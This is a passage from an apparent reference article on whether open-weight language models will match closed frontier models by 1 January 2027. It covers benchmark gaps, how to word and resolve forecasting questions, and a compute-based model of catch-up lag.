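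The claim was too strong. K2 Thinking scores 4.4 points below GPT-5 on the ECI, which combines many more tests. GPT-5 was also no longer the leading model on 1 January, because Google released Gemini 3 Pro twelve days after K2 Thinking and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December.

Epoch AI classes the licences for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 as unrestricted and the licence for K2 Thinking as restricted. Requiring an unrestricted licence would not have changed this row, but it would have replaced DeepSeek-V3 with Phi-4, which scored two points lower, in the 2025 row.

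### From Meta to Chinese developers

Meta never held the lead among open-weight models for long after 2023. It led on the ECI with the first LLaMA and then Llama 2, until Yi-34B overtook it in November 2023. It regained the lead with Llama 3 in April 2024 and kept it for 19 days. It led again with Llama 3.1 405B for 58 days, until Qwen2.5-72B passed it by a third of a point on 19 September 2024. An American company led again for two weeks that December, with Phi-4. In the May 2026 edition of the ECI, every open-weight leader from DeepSeek V3 onward is Chinese.

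Meta released its next attempt, Llama 4, in April 2025, and it did poorly. Maverick, the stronger of the two Llama 4 models in Epoch's table, scores 133.1. This is level with the December 2024 version of DeepSeek-V3 and almost seven points below R1, which had come out ten weeks before Llama 4.

A year later Meta, which had once led the development of open models, was back near the frontier with Muse Spark (155.1), but it did not release the weights. In October 2026 its closed model Muse Wonder Full scored one point more than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro* on the Belarusian technology site kv.by.

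No single Chinese company has taken Meta's place. On the Artificial Analysis index the open lead has passed around all year:

- Z.ai had it in January with GLM-4.7, lost it to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 at the end of that month and regained it in February with GLM-5, which scored 50, as *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports.
- Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro shared it at the end of April, as Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) records.
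- DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 shared it in June.
- Moonshot took it back in July with Kimi K3.

That is five companies in seven months. For a forecaster, the number of companies matters more than their nationality, because the open side of the comparison no longer depends on one company's schedule or willingness to publish.

Usage has moved the same way. Mozilla reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic, and its users are probably keener than most on cheap open models.

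American companies have started releasing open models again. Mozilla notes that a major US laboratory returned to open weights over the summer, probably meaning Meta, which released Muse Glimmer in August. Thinking Machines followed in the autumn with Inkling 2 Mini, which scores only 20 on version 5 of the index, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Amazon's Ergo is the best American open model this December, and by Raschka's measure it was almost six months behind the best closed models when it came out.

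### The position in early December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best model that anyone can download. Moonshot announced it on 24 October and released the weights by 4 November, as promised. A report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, gives the release date as 5 November, which may only reflect the time difference. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at each step. The weights take up 5.6 terabytes at standard precision and 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, far more than any home graphics card can hold.

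The downloadable model differs slightly from the one Moonshot first announced. As the model got better at finding software vulnerabilities, Moonshot decided to remove cybersecurity material from both stages of training for the open-weight version. On Moonshot's own test of recently discovered vulnerabilities, the original solved 90.5% of the tasks and the version without this material solved 81.0%, kv.by reports. Artificial Analysis published its first scores in October, before the weights were released, so it must have tested a version on Moonshot's servers. None of the nine tests in its current index is mainly about hacking, so the effect on the overall score is probably small. Still, a careful judge would want scores for the downloadable version.

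The other open-weight candidates are further back:

| Model | Developer | Can people download it? | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Yes, since the summer | 11 points below K3.1 Pro on version 4.3 of the index |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | Yes, since September | Best downloadable model on version 4.3 until K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Yes | 32 on version 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Yes | 32 on version 5 |
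| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Yes, since early November | Below K3.1 Pro |
| Ergo | Amazon | Yes, since this autumn | Below K3.1 Pro |

The two scores of 32 come from IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, which reports that no model with published weights scored higher on 28 October, so MiMo-V2.6-Pro must have either scored 32 or less or not been scored yet. Large 4 and Ergo are placed based on Raschka's finding that no open-weight model better than K3.1 Pro had appeared by 3 December.

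Fable 5.2, a closed model, leads the table with 65. The other main candidates for best closed model are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If either scores above 65, the gap between the best closed and open models is wider than 18 points; otherwise it stays at 18.

Results on individual tests are much less one-sided. In the results that Moonshot published with the weights, K3.1 Pro scores 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks on a computer's command line. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 66.4% and the September version of GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. On HLE-Diamond, a selection of very hard reasoning and knowledge questions, K3.1 Pro scores far lower than the other two, with 39.4% against 60.9% for Opus 5.5 and 65.8% for Astra. On ExploitGym, a hacking test, Astra's score is twice that of K3.1 Pro.

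Developers choose which tests to publish, so a ranking that Moonshot doesn't control is useful. Agent Arena estimates how much each model improves on the average, using signs of success or annoyance in real users' sessions, such as praise, complaints and failed commands. IT之家 reports that after more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among the open-weight models and thirteenth overall. Such lists often count several settings of one model separately, so thirteenth place may understate how well it did, but it is still hard to call K3.1 Pro the best model available.

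### Whether the gap closed or widened this autumn

PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reported on 5 November that the gap had "narrowed again this week". A week earlier, IT之家 had reported that it had grown from 3 points to 12, and by late November it was 18. These reports are compatible because they are based on different models and different versions of the index.

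Moonshot and Mistral both present their models as useful for finance. In Moonshot's table, K3.1 Pro scores 58.6% on a test called Frontier Finance, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 45.0% but behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 60.8%. Part of the PYMNTS case is that K3.1 Pro beat Astra on a financial research test, but beating Astra does not put the open model at the frontier even on Frontier Finance.

The next table shows the Artificial Analysis index through the year. It includes open models whose developers had promised the weights but not yet published them, because the press usually counted these models.

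| Date in 2026 | Index version | Best closed model available | Best open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Before 4.1 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 |
| 16 June | 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8, 56 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | 12 |
| July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 (weights promised) | 3 |
| Late October | 4.3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 55 (weights promised) | 3 |
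| 28 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 (weights promised) | 12 |
| Late November | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 |

The June scores are from Artificial Analysis (2026), which also gives Fable 5 a score of 60 but lists it as unavailable at the time. The July scores are from The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

The gap grew by 15 points between late October and late November, from 3 to 18. Nine of those points came from the new tests in version 5. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both version 4.3 and version 5, while K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46, although neither model had changed. The other six came from new results in November, when Fable 5.2 scored seven points more than Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro gained a point.

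Much the same thing happened in the spring. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 doubled from 6 points in April to 12 in June, because GPT-5.5 scored 5 points lower on the new version and Kimi scored 11 lower.

The change that autumn was larger if we count only models with published weights. On 28 October the best score among them was 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5. A week later Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights and the gap fell to 12 points, so by this measure PYMNTS was right about that week.

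### Why version 5 was harder on Kimi

IT之家 attributes the widening mainly to secret test material. For the first time, 60% of the index's weight rests on private tests or hidden answers, so developers gain less by training towards public questions. This explanation fits the difference between public and private tests that other analysts have found, but it is probably incomplete.

One reason for doubt is that version 5 spreads all models' scores further apart, even those of a single closed model set to think for different lengths of time. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest thinking settings rose from 20 points to 29 under the new version, and the gap for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20. If K3.1 Pro's old deficit of 3 points had grown in the same proportions, it would now be 4 to 6. It is 12, so the wider spread explains some of the increase but not most of it.

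The new mix of subjects also matters. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the score each. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%. In Artificial Analysis' own runs, Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it and K3.1 Pro 37%, which puts Kimi three index points behind. Terminal-Bench-Science, where the model carries out scientific work at the command line, has a weight of 15%, and K3.1 Pro loses almost four more points there on Moonshot's figures. Together the two tests account for about seven of the twelve points, and Artificial Analysis lists HLE-Diamond as not private. Kimi does seem to be weaker at hard science and obscure knowledge, apart from any training towards public tests.

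K3.1 Pro and other open models still do well on coding under the new version. K3.1 Pro has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a proposed change to a real open-source project is good enough for the project to accept, and a change that fails any essential check scores zero. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 28% on it, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7% and K3.1 Pro at 25.5%. The gap could reasonably seem small to a company that mostly wants code written, but not to a research laboratory.

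The result is less alarming on the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched together with version 5. As Raschka's figures showed, K3.1 Pro is level with Fable 5.1 from early September but behind Fable 5.2. So people can now download a model about as good as the best ones on sale three months ago, but none that matches today's best.

### What could change before 1 January

The leading open-weight model on the ECI changed between 4 December and 1 January in two of the last three years, to Mixtral in 2023 and to Phi-4 and then DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. The leading closed model also changed in two of the three, to o1 in 2024 and GPT-5.2 Pro in 2025. Over the same weeks, the gap between the open and closed leaders narrowed slightly in 2023, from 8.6 points to 8.3, but widened from 7.3 to 9.7 in 2024 and from 7.0 to 7.7 in 2025.

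An open model would need an unusually large jump to match Fable 5.2 this month. Moonshot took three months to get from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, which scored 11 points higher on version 4.3. DeepSeek is perhaps the most likely to surprise. It published a Pro version of V4, but the V4.1 model in these comparisons is a Flash version, so a V4.1 Pro would be a natural next release. This is a guess based on the names, and DeepSeek has not announced a date.

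A model that is good enough could also have its weights published too late to count. Moonshot sold K3.1 Pro through its own services for 11 days before it published the weights, and it had followed the same order with K3 in July. If it leaves a similar gap next time, the weights of a model announced after about 20 December will still be unpublished on 1 January.

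## How a yearly question can be judged

The writer of a yearly question has to make several choices in advance, such as whether weights promised for January count on 1 January. Some of these choices can change the answer even when everyone agrees about how good the models are.

### What the writer has to settle

Licences have mattered less than one might expect from the arguments about them. If the question had required an unrestricted licence on 1 January 2025, Phi-4 would have replaced DeepSeek-V3, and the score gap would have widened from 9.7 points to 11.6. The snapshot lag would have stayed at 111 days, because both models beat the best closed model of summer 2024 but fell short of the ones OpenAI released on 12 September. Accepting any licence is therefore the simplest policy. A writer who wants a stricter one can use Epoch AI's classes, shown in the table, which separate unrestricted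 licences from those that restrict use or forbid commercial use.

Either way, forecasters need to know before they start. In Manifold's *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?*, a trader asked whether models under Meta's Llama licence counted and got the reply "I'm not going to quibble about terms like that." A note that they probably would count appeared on the page only in July 2025, less than six months before the deadline.

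Counting promised weights makes a bigger difference. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a 12-point gap with version 5 of its index, but the gap would have been 26 points without Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had only been promised. A judge who used the 12-point figure would have counted a model that the public did not have, so the criteria should require a working download at a stated hour.

The writer also has to decide which closed models count. In mid-June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the index but was "currently unavailable", according to Artificial Analysis. The gap was 16 points with that model and 12 without it. Other models are sold only to a few customers, such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI limits to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A question could reasonably include restricted and unreleased models,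 but a judge will often have no score for them. Epoch classes two systems in its table as unreleased, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, and neither has an ECI score.

A single model can have several scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on version 5 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 when version 5 came out (it has since gained a point), 11 points ahead of Opus at the lowest setting and 12 behind it at the highest. Since the question is about the frontier, the best available setting seems the right one to use.

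Statistical ties are harder to judge. Epoch treats an open model as level if it comes out ahead in 5% of random repetitions, which favours models that few people have tested, because their scores are less certain. Alibaba's closed model Qwen3-Max scores 144.9 on the ECI, nine points below GPT-5.2 Pro, but its interval runs up to 159.4, well above GPT-5.2 Pro's central estimate. An open model with equally patchy results could tie with a much better one. Comparing central estimates avoids this bias, though they are noisy too.

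Finally, evaluators need time to test models that come out just before the date. DeepSeek released V3 six days before 1 January 2025. DeepSeek V4 Pro still had no ECI score 34 days after its release. The waits that question writers allow vary a lot:

- Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an open-source model that ranks in the top 35* (2025) closed on 1 October 2025 and allowed two weeks before resolution.
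- Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), which compares the United States with other countries on 1 January 2027, has a scheduled resolution date of 1 June, five months later.

A long wait doesn't distort the comparison if the judge counts only models released by 1 January, but the index could change in the meantime.

### Four rules

After making those choices, the writer still needs a rule for turning scores into a Yes or a No. Let T be 1 January, and let O(T) and C(T) again be the best open-weight and best closed scores.

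#### Outright first place

The test is whether O(T) > C(T). Anyone can check this against a ranking without having to justify a threshold, and it fits the strictest sense of "frontier".

However, the answer has been No for a long time. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* counts twenty models that have held the lead since GPT-4, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Forecasters would learn little from another No, because the answer would be the same whether an open model was one point behind or twenty.

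A Yes might not mean much either, because the leader can change within days. Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points at its launch. The next day Google claimed first place for Gemini 4 Carbon with 59, as PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* reports. Two weeks later Fable 5.2 had passed it with 65. An open model that led by one point on 1 January might be first only because of measurement error or because few rival models had come out in the previous two weeks.

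FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) requires an open-weight model to hold first place on at least a quarter of the days in 2027, with each tied day counting as half. This prevents a brief, lucky lead from deciding the answer, but it makes the question about the whole year rather than one date.

#### A maximum score gap

The test is C(T) − O(T) ≤ m. Eight ECI points is a natural value for m, since that was the average gap Epoch found in the first five months of 2026. This rule comes closest to what people mean by the leading group, and the gap widens as soon as a closed developer releases a better model.

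Its weakness is that the gap in points depends on which questions the test includes. One component of version 5 is CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%, a gap of 27 percentage points. If both models can also solve the 30 dropped questions, the same answers on the other 40 would give a gap of only about 15 points on the full set.

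A threshold in points therefore works only with the index it was written for. Eight ECI points have no known equivalent on the Artificial Analysis index, so a judge who loses access to the ECI can't apply the same number there.

#### A maximum snapshot lag

The test is S(T) ≤ d, where S(T) is the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight score. If d is six months, the best open-weight model must score higher than every closed model released before the previous 1 July. The judge then needs only two scores and no record of which models overtook which.

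The lag depends on the order of the models' scores, not the distance between them, so stretching the scale doesn't change it. Dropping easy physics questions changes the lag only if it changes that order. A lag of "six months" also means the same on any index. The comparison includes only closed models released by 30 June, so nobody has to wait for tests of closed models released at Christmas.

That last advantage is also the rule's main defect, because a closed developer could release something far beyond all existing models on 31 December and the answer would still be Yes. OpenAI's release of o1 on 17 December 2024 raised the best closed score by six points, but the lag on 1 January 2025 was the same as it would have been without o1. The lag can also change by months when two scores are almost equal.

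The question must also be worded carefully. Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, which a user copied from a list by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, is about the release lag in 2027. It defines its dates well. A closed model's release is the day a broad audience, such as anyone in the United States, can first use it, and an open model's release is the day people can download it. But the choice of benchmarks is left open, and if several open models improve on one another "only very marginally", the judge should use the earliest model's date.

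That clause could have changed the result a lot at the start of 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best open-weight model, with a release lag of 229 days. Alibaba's Qwen3, released four months earlier, had scored less than a point lower. If the judge considers that improvement "very marginal", they count from Qwen3's release and the lag falls to 100 days.

#### A vote by named judges

The question's writer can name a panel of, say, five people who each give a written answer by a fixed date, and the majority decides the outcome. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes such a "resolution council" for questions that have no other source of resolution. Judges can allow for a faulty benchmark, or for an impressive new model that nobody has tested on the standard benchmarks.

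Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* included a question on which organisation would have the most intelligent publicly available model on 31 December 2024, as judged by members of the forecasting group Samotsvety. The options were six American companies or laboratories and "Other". They did not name DeepSeek, which had published the best open-weight model five days before that date. The omission probably didn't matter for a question about first place, but it shows how quickly a list of contenders can go out of date.

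The bigger problem is that forecasters have to predict the judges as well as the models. Traders disagreed about the LeCun question even though it had a single judge, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a fairly detailed text. Some thought being "more cost-efficient" was enough for a Yes. Others pointed to the next sentence, which required open models to fill the leaderboards or take most business spending on inference (running trained models). One trader objected that nobody outside the companies could measure that spending. Five judges would reduce any one person's influence, but they would still need to agree on what "frontier" meant.

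### The rules applied to three dates

The table applies the rules to the best open-weight and closed models on each date. The figures for 2025 and 2026 are central estimates from Epoch's May 2026 edition.

| Rule | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright first place | No (9.7 points behind) | No (7.7 points behind) | No (18 points behind on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, 47 to 65) |
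| Gap of at most 8 ECI points | No (9.7 points) | Yes (7.7 points) | Unclear (5 points on 1 September, before the current leaders came out) |
| Snapshot lag of at most 6 months | Yes (3.6 months) | No (8.5 months) | Yes (4 months on the Progress Index) |
| Vote by named judges | No vote, but Metaculus' administrators resolved the yearly question Yes | No vote, and Metaculus annulled its item | No judges named |

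The gap rule and the lag rule give opposite answers in both years with ECI scores. For 1 January 2026, the answer is Yes under the gap rule ("8 ECI points") and No under the lag rule ("6 months"). For 1 January 2025, the answer is No under the gap rule and Yes under the lag rule.

This is because the closed frontier moved at different speeds in 2024 and 2025. Between the summer and the end of 2024, the best closed score rose from 130.0 to 142.8, mostly because of OpenAI's reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 was only a few months behind, but closed models had improved a lot in those months. Between April and December 2025, the best closed score rose only from 147.3 to 154.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 was closer in points, but closed models had taken more than eight months to cover that gap. The two rules will tend to disagree whenever closed progress is unusually fast or slow.

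Neither answer for 2026 is secure. The gap was only 0.3 points under the limit, and a judge who rated V3.2 equal to o3-pro would have found a lag of about five months and answered Yes. The lag result for 2025 is a little safer because V3 scored three points higher than the best closed model released before July 2024.

Mozilla took the five-point gap for 2027 from Epoch's index on 1 September. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Moonshot has published K3.1 Pro, so the figure no longer shows the current gap. The lag is easier to project. K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released on 1 September, which will be 122 days old on 1 January. K3.1 Pro therefore already meets the six-month test on the Progress Index, and no closed release this month can change that. It would miss a 120-day limit by two days.

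The six-month rule also reproduces both of Metaculus's results. It gives No for 1 January 2024, because Mixtral scored below GPT-4, which had been on sale since March 2023, and it gives Yes for 1 January 2025. The eight-point rule gives No for both dates. Two results are too few to show what the administrators had in mind, and the ECI did not exist when they resolved the question for 2024. Still, the match gives anyone continuing the old series some reason to prefer the six-month rule.

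### Why a fixed benchmark stops working

All three numerical rules need a score. Naming one well-known benchmark makes a question precise, but that benchmark may stop separating the best models before a yearly series ends. The Metaculus series ran to 2028, and the benchmark named in October 2023 might have been MMLU, which already no longer separates them.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in Python projects, shows how fast this can happen. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the best score rose from 55% when forecasters began making predictions for 2025 to 80.9% by the end of the year. Suppose a question had allowed an open model to trail the best model by five percentage points. That gap would have grown from a ninth of the problems the best model still got wrong to about a quarter, making the same allowance much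 more generous. When scores are near the top, almost every good model passes a test like this, and a handful of problems decide first place.

Faulty questions make high scores less reliable. If 5% of a test's answer key is wrong, those errors are a small part of what a model scoring 55% gets wrong, but they could account for five of the seven percentage points that a model scoring 93% misses. At that level, a model might gain by reproducing the mistakes in the key. Artificial Analysis revised ambiguous or wrong questions in its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, for version 5, and removed questions that were too easy or already public. Models score two points lower on the new version on average, but the median change is only 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest.

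Evaluators drop tests that are no longer useful. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, from its index because it was "now saturated". Version 5 removed three more tests the following month. According to One Useful Thing, METR's measure of task length reached 17 hours in April 2026, and METR then said its methods could no longer measure the best models accurately. A yearly question tied to any of these measures would have lost its source or most of its meaning.

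A composite index lasts longer because its owner can replace the parts, but replacing them changes the total for reasons unrelated to the models. Artificial Analysis used at least six versions of its index between January and October 2026: 4.0, 4.1, 4.1.1, 4.2, 4.3 and 5. Even the smallest update, version 4.1.1, raised scores slightly. Artificial Analysis released it in August mainly to improve the AI models that grade the answers.

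The index's rebuild in late October, which widened the gap from 3 points to 12, is the clearest warning. If a question had counted promised weights and allowed a gap of five index points, its answer would have changed from Yes on 26 October to No on 27 October. The question's writer could hardly have planned for this by naming the tests in advance, because Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 on the same day that it became 15% of the index.

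The timing of a revision can also make a question hard to judge. Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of its index in January 2026, and *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how it replaced older tests. Someone using the index at the end of that month to settle a question about 1 January would have found a scale that didn't exist on that date.

Question writers can specify a fixed version of an index, but evaluators have little reason to run retired tests on new models, so that version soon lacks the scores needed to judge the question. It is better to use an index designed to stay comparable as its tests change, such as the ECI or the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant to track capability "on one continuous scale". Both can still revise past scores, so the judge should take every score from a single edition.

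### A tightly written question

*Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026), a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open, is a good example of careful wording. It concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions in more than 100 subjects. At about 5 p.m. Eastern Time on 18 December, the judge will open a specified dashboard of the Center for AI Safety, one of the test's creators, and sort a specified column. If two organisations tie, the one whose model reached the score first wins. If a company has been acquired, its successor takes its place.

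A Manifold question about the same year is much looser. It asks whether an open model will beat Claude Opus 4.5, and it names several leaderboards. The open model can qualify by doing better in "at least one major benchmark category" where Opus 4.5 led, or by showing "clear overall superiority". A judge could resolve the question Yes under the first condition for almost any strong model by choosing the right category. The second condition is open to dispute. Kimi K2.6, released in April, scores 151.6 on the ECI and Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, so Kimi K2.6 is ahead, but not clearly.

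These arguments don't arise with the Good Judgment Open question, partly because it is narrower. It covers how organisations rank on one test, whether or not anyone can download their models. One option groups all Chinese organisations together, but that doesn't show how open models rank, because some of those organisations' best models are closed.

The text specifies the hour and the tie-break but names no fallback if the Center changes the column before 18 December. Such a change is a real possibility, because the Center and the company Scale AI have already produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam with 1,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis switched to it in October.

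### Proposed criteria

This reference proposes the wording below, which no forecasting site has adopted. The main source is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The wording uses the six-month lag because a judge can apply that threshold unchanged to a fallback index. The only other numerical threshold that allows this is first place, which would almost always give a No. The wording defines "frontier" generously, since it ignores whatever closed developers release in the second half of the year. A site should open the question at least a year ahead, because by December the answer may be nearly settled, as it is now.

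The question resolves Yes if, at 00:00 UTC on 1 January, any member of the public can download the full weights of a language model that scores higher than every closed model released before the previous 1 July. Otherwise it resolves No. The weights can be under any licence, but a promise to release them doesn't count. A closed model counts as released once the public in at least one country could buy access without vetting, even briefly. Each model's score is its best at any setting. The judge uses the central estimates on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 12:00 UTC on 31 March. If the index then lacks scores for open-weight models released in the six months before 1 January, or for closed models released in the six months before 1 July, the judge applies the same test to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. If that index lacks them too, the judge annuls the question. A new index version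 alone is not a reason to annul it.

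## Compute, efficiency and distillation: what sets the length of the lag

The companies that publish the best open-weight models have far less compute than the leading closed developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Open models still catch up within months, because reaching a given level of ability takes much less compute once somebody has done it. The length of the lag depends mainly on how much less compute the open developers have and how fast the amount needed falls.

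### From a compute ratio to a lag

Suppose the leader trains a model with F_L operations. Over the following year researchers clean up the training data, improve the architecture and learn which training settings work, so the same ability takes fewer operations. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is F_L / g^t. A follower who can afford F_F operations catches up when F_L / g^t = F_F, which gives

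lag in years = ln(F_L / F_F) / ln(g).

If g is 10, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is one year behind, and a follower with a hundredth is two years behind. If the compute ratio and g stay constant, so does the lag, even while both sides improve quickly. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that this is why the gap between Chinese and American models has changed so little.

### How fast the requirement falls

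Estimates of g run from about 3 to about 60. Part of that spread is plain uncertainty, but researchers have also measured different things.

The low estimates mostly concern pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated a gain of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects similar figures, including a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

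Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, got a central estimate of 6. They assumed that

C = k ln(F) + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta trained each generation with a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. C therefore stays the same if ln(F) falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, which is a sixfold cut in compute.

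The range around that estimate of 6 runs from 1 to 50. The first two Llama generations imply gains of 4 to 5 times a year, while the third implies 20, and the researchers don't know why. They also left out distilled models, so 6 is an estimate of progress without much help from a stronger model.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Its author acknowledges that the number is very uncertain. One of his earlier papers treated all laboratories as equally good at any given time, and a critic argued that this assumption could have led the paper to overestimate the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

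The formula needs the rate at which followers catch up, which may be faster than the rate at which the leaders' own methods improve, because followers know the result is possible and can learn from the finished model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also posted on its site, tries to measure the catch-up rate directly. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, it takes the models that reached the score with less compute than any before them and fits a line through them. The lines imply that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of between 2 and 30,000 a year, with a median of 16 and a weighted mean close to 60.

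The median is more trustworthy, because it didn't move when the author dropped just two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, while the mean fell to 44. A commenter thought even the lower figures were too high, because newer models are trained closer to the tests and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. But the same commenter's forecast implied about a 13-fold fall in a year. MIRI gives the author's overall expectation as 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

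### GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5 therefore took about 11.4 times as much. The formula gives these lags:

| Gain per year (g) | Where the figure comes from | Lag behind GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The 2024 paper, pre-training only | 27 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, without distilled models | 16 months |
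| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 13 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 11 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted mean | 7 months |

The real lag was a little over 8 months. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's ECI score on 20 April 2026, 256 days after GPT-5's release. No open-weight model appears to have passed it earlier. Kimi K2.5 fell 1.8 points short in January, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 fell 0.06 points short on 7 April.

We can also solve the formula for g. A ratio of 11.4 and a lag of 256 days give a g of about 32, which is twice MIRI's median and about five times the estimate that leaves out distilled models. But both inputs are uncertain. Epoch gives no compute figure for K2.6, so the ratio uses K2.5's, and Moonshot may well have trained K2.6 for longer. The lag's starting date is also debatable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218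 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable.

| Assumption | Implied g |
|---|---|
| As above | 32 |
| K2.6 took twice as much compute as K2.5 | 12 |
| The clock starts 114 days before GPT-5's release | 11 |
| K2.5 counts as level with GPT-5 | 170 |

Moonshot presumably also spent some time on testing, so 11 is probably too low. A second pair of models gives almost the same answer as the first. Epoch guesses that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25 operations. The first open-weight model to pass o1 on the ECI seems to have been the July 2025 version of Qwen3, which took 4.8 × 10^24 and arrived 220 days after o1. That implies a g of 34. The estimates for both closed models are rough, so the close match is partly luck, but a catch-up rate between 10 and 40 seems more likely than one of 3 or 6.

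### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that compute limits the follower, which is not always true. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with nearly twice the 2.1 × 10^25 operations that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, but passed GPT-4 only 16 months after GPT-4's release. Because the ratio is below 1 in this case, the formula gives a negative lag. Meta still had to gather the chips, work out a recipe and complete the training run, and greater efficiency would not have let it skip those steps.

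More compute doesn't guarantee a better model either. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 110 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.5 came out five weeks later and scored two points lower. R1 was a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 was not. A developer that quickly adopts a method this effective can produce a model that outperforms much bigger ones that lack it.

Subject to those limits, cutting a follower's compute delays it less when g is high. Halving its compute adds ln(2) / ln(g) years to its lag, which is 4.6 months if g is 6 but only 2.4 months if g is 32. Slowing the catch-up rate can matter more. A fall in g from 32 to 10 would lengthen the lag behind GPT-5 from 8.4 months to 12.7. Restricting chips alone would cause the same delay only if it cut the follower's compute to less than a third of its original level.

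The reason followers catch up so fast matters because closed developers can try to stop them if they mostly learn from the closed models' answers, but can't do much if they mostly use published research.

### Research, staff and data

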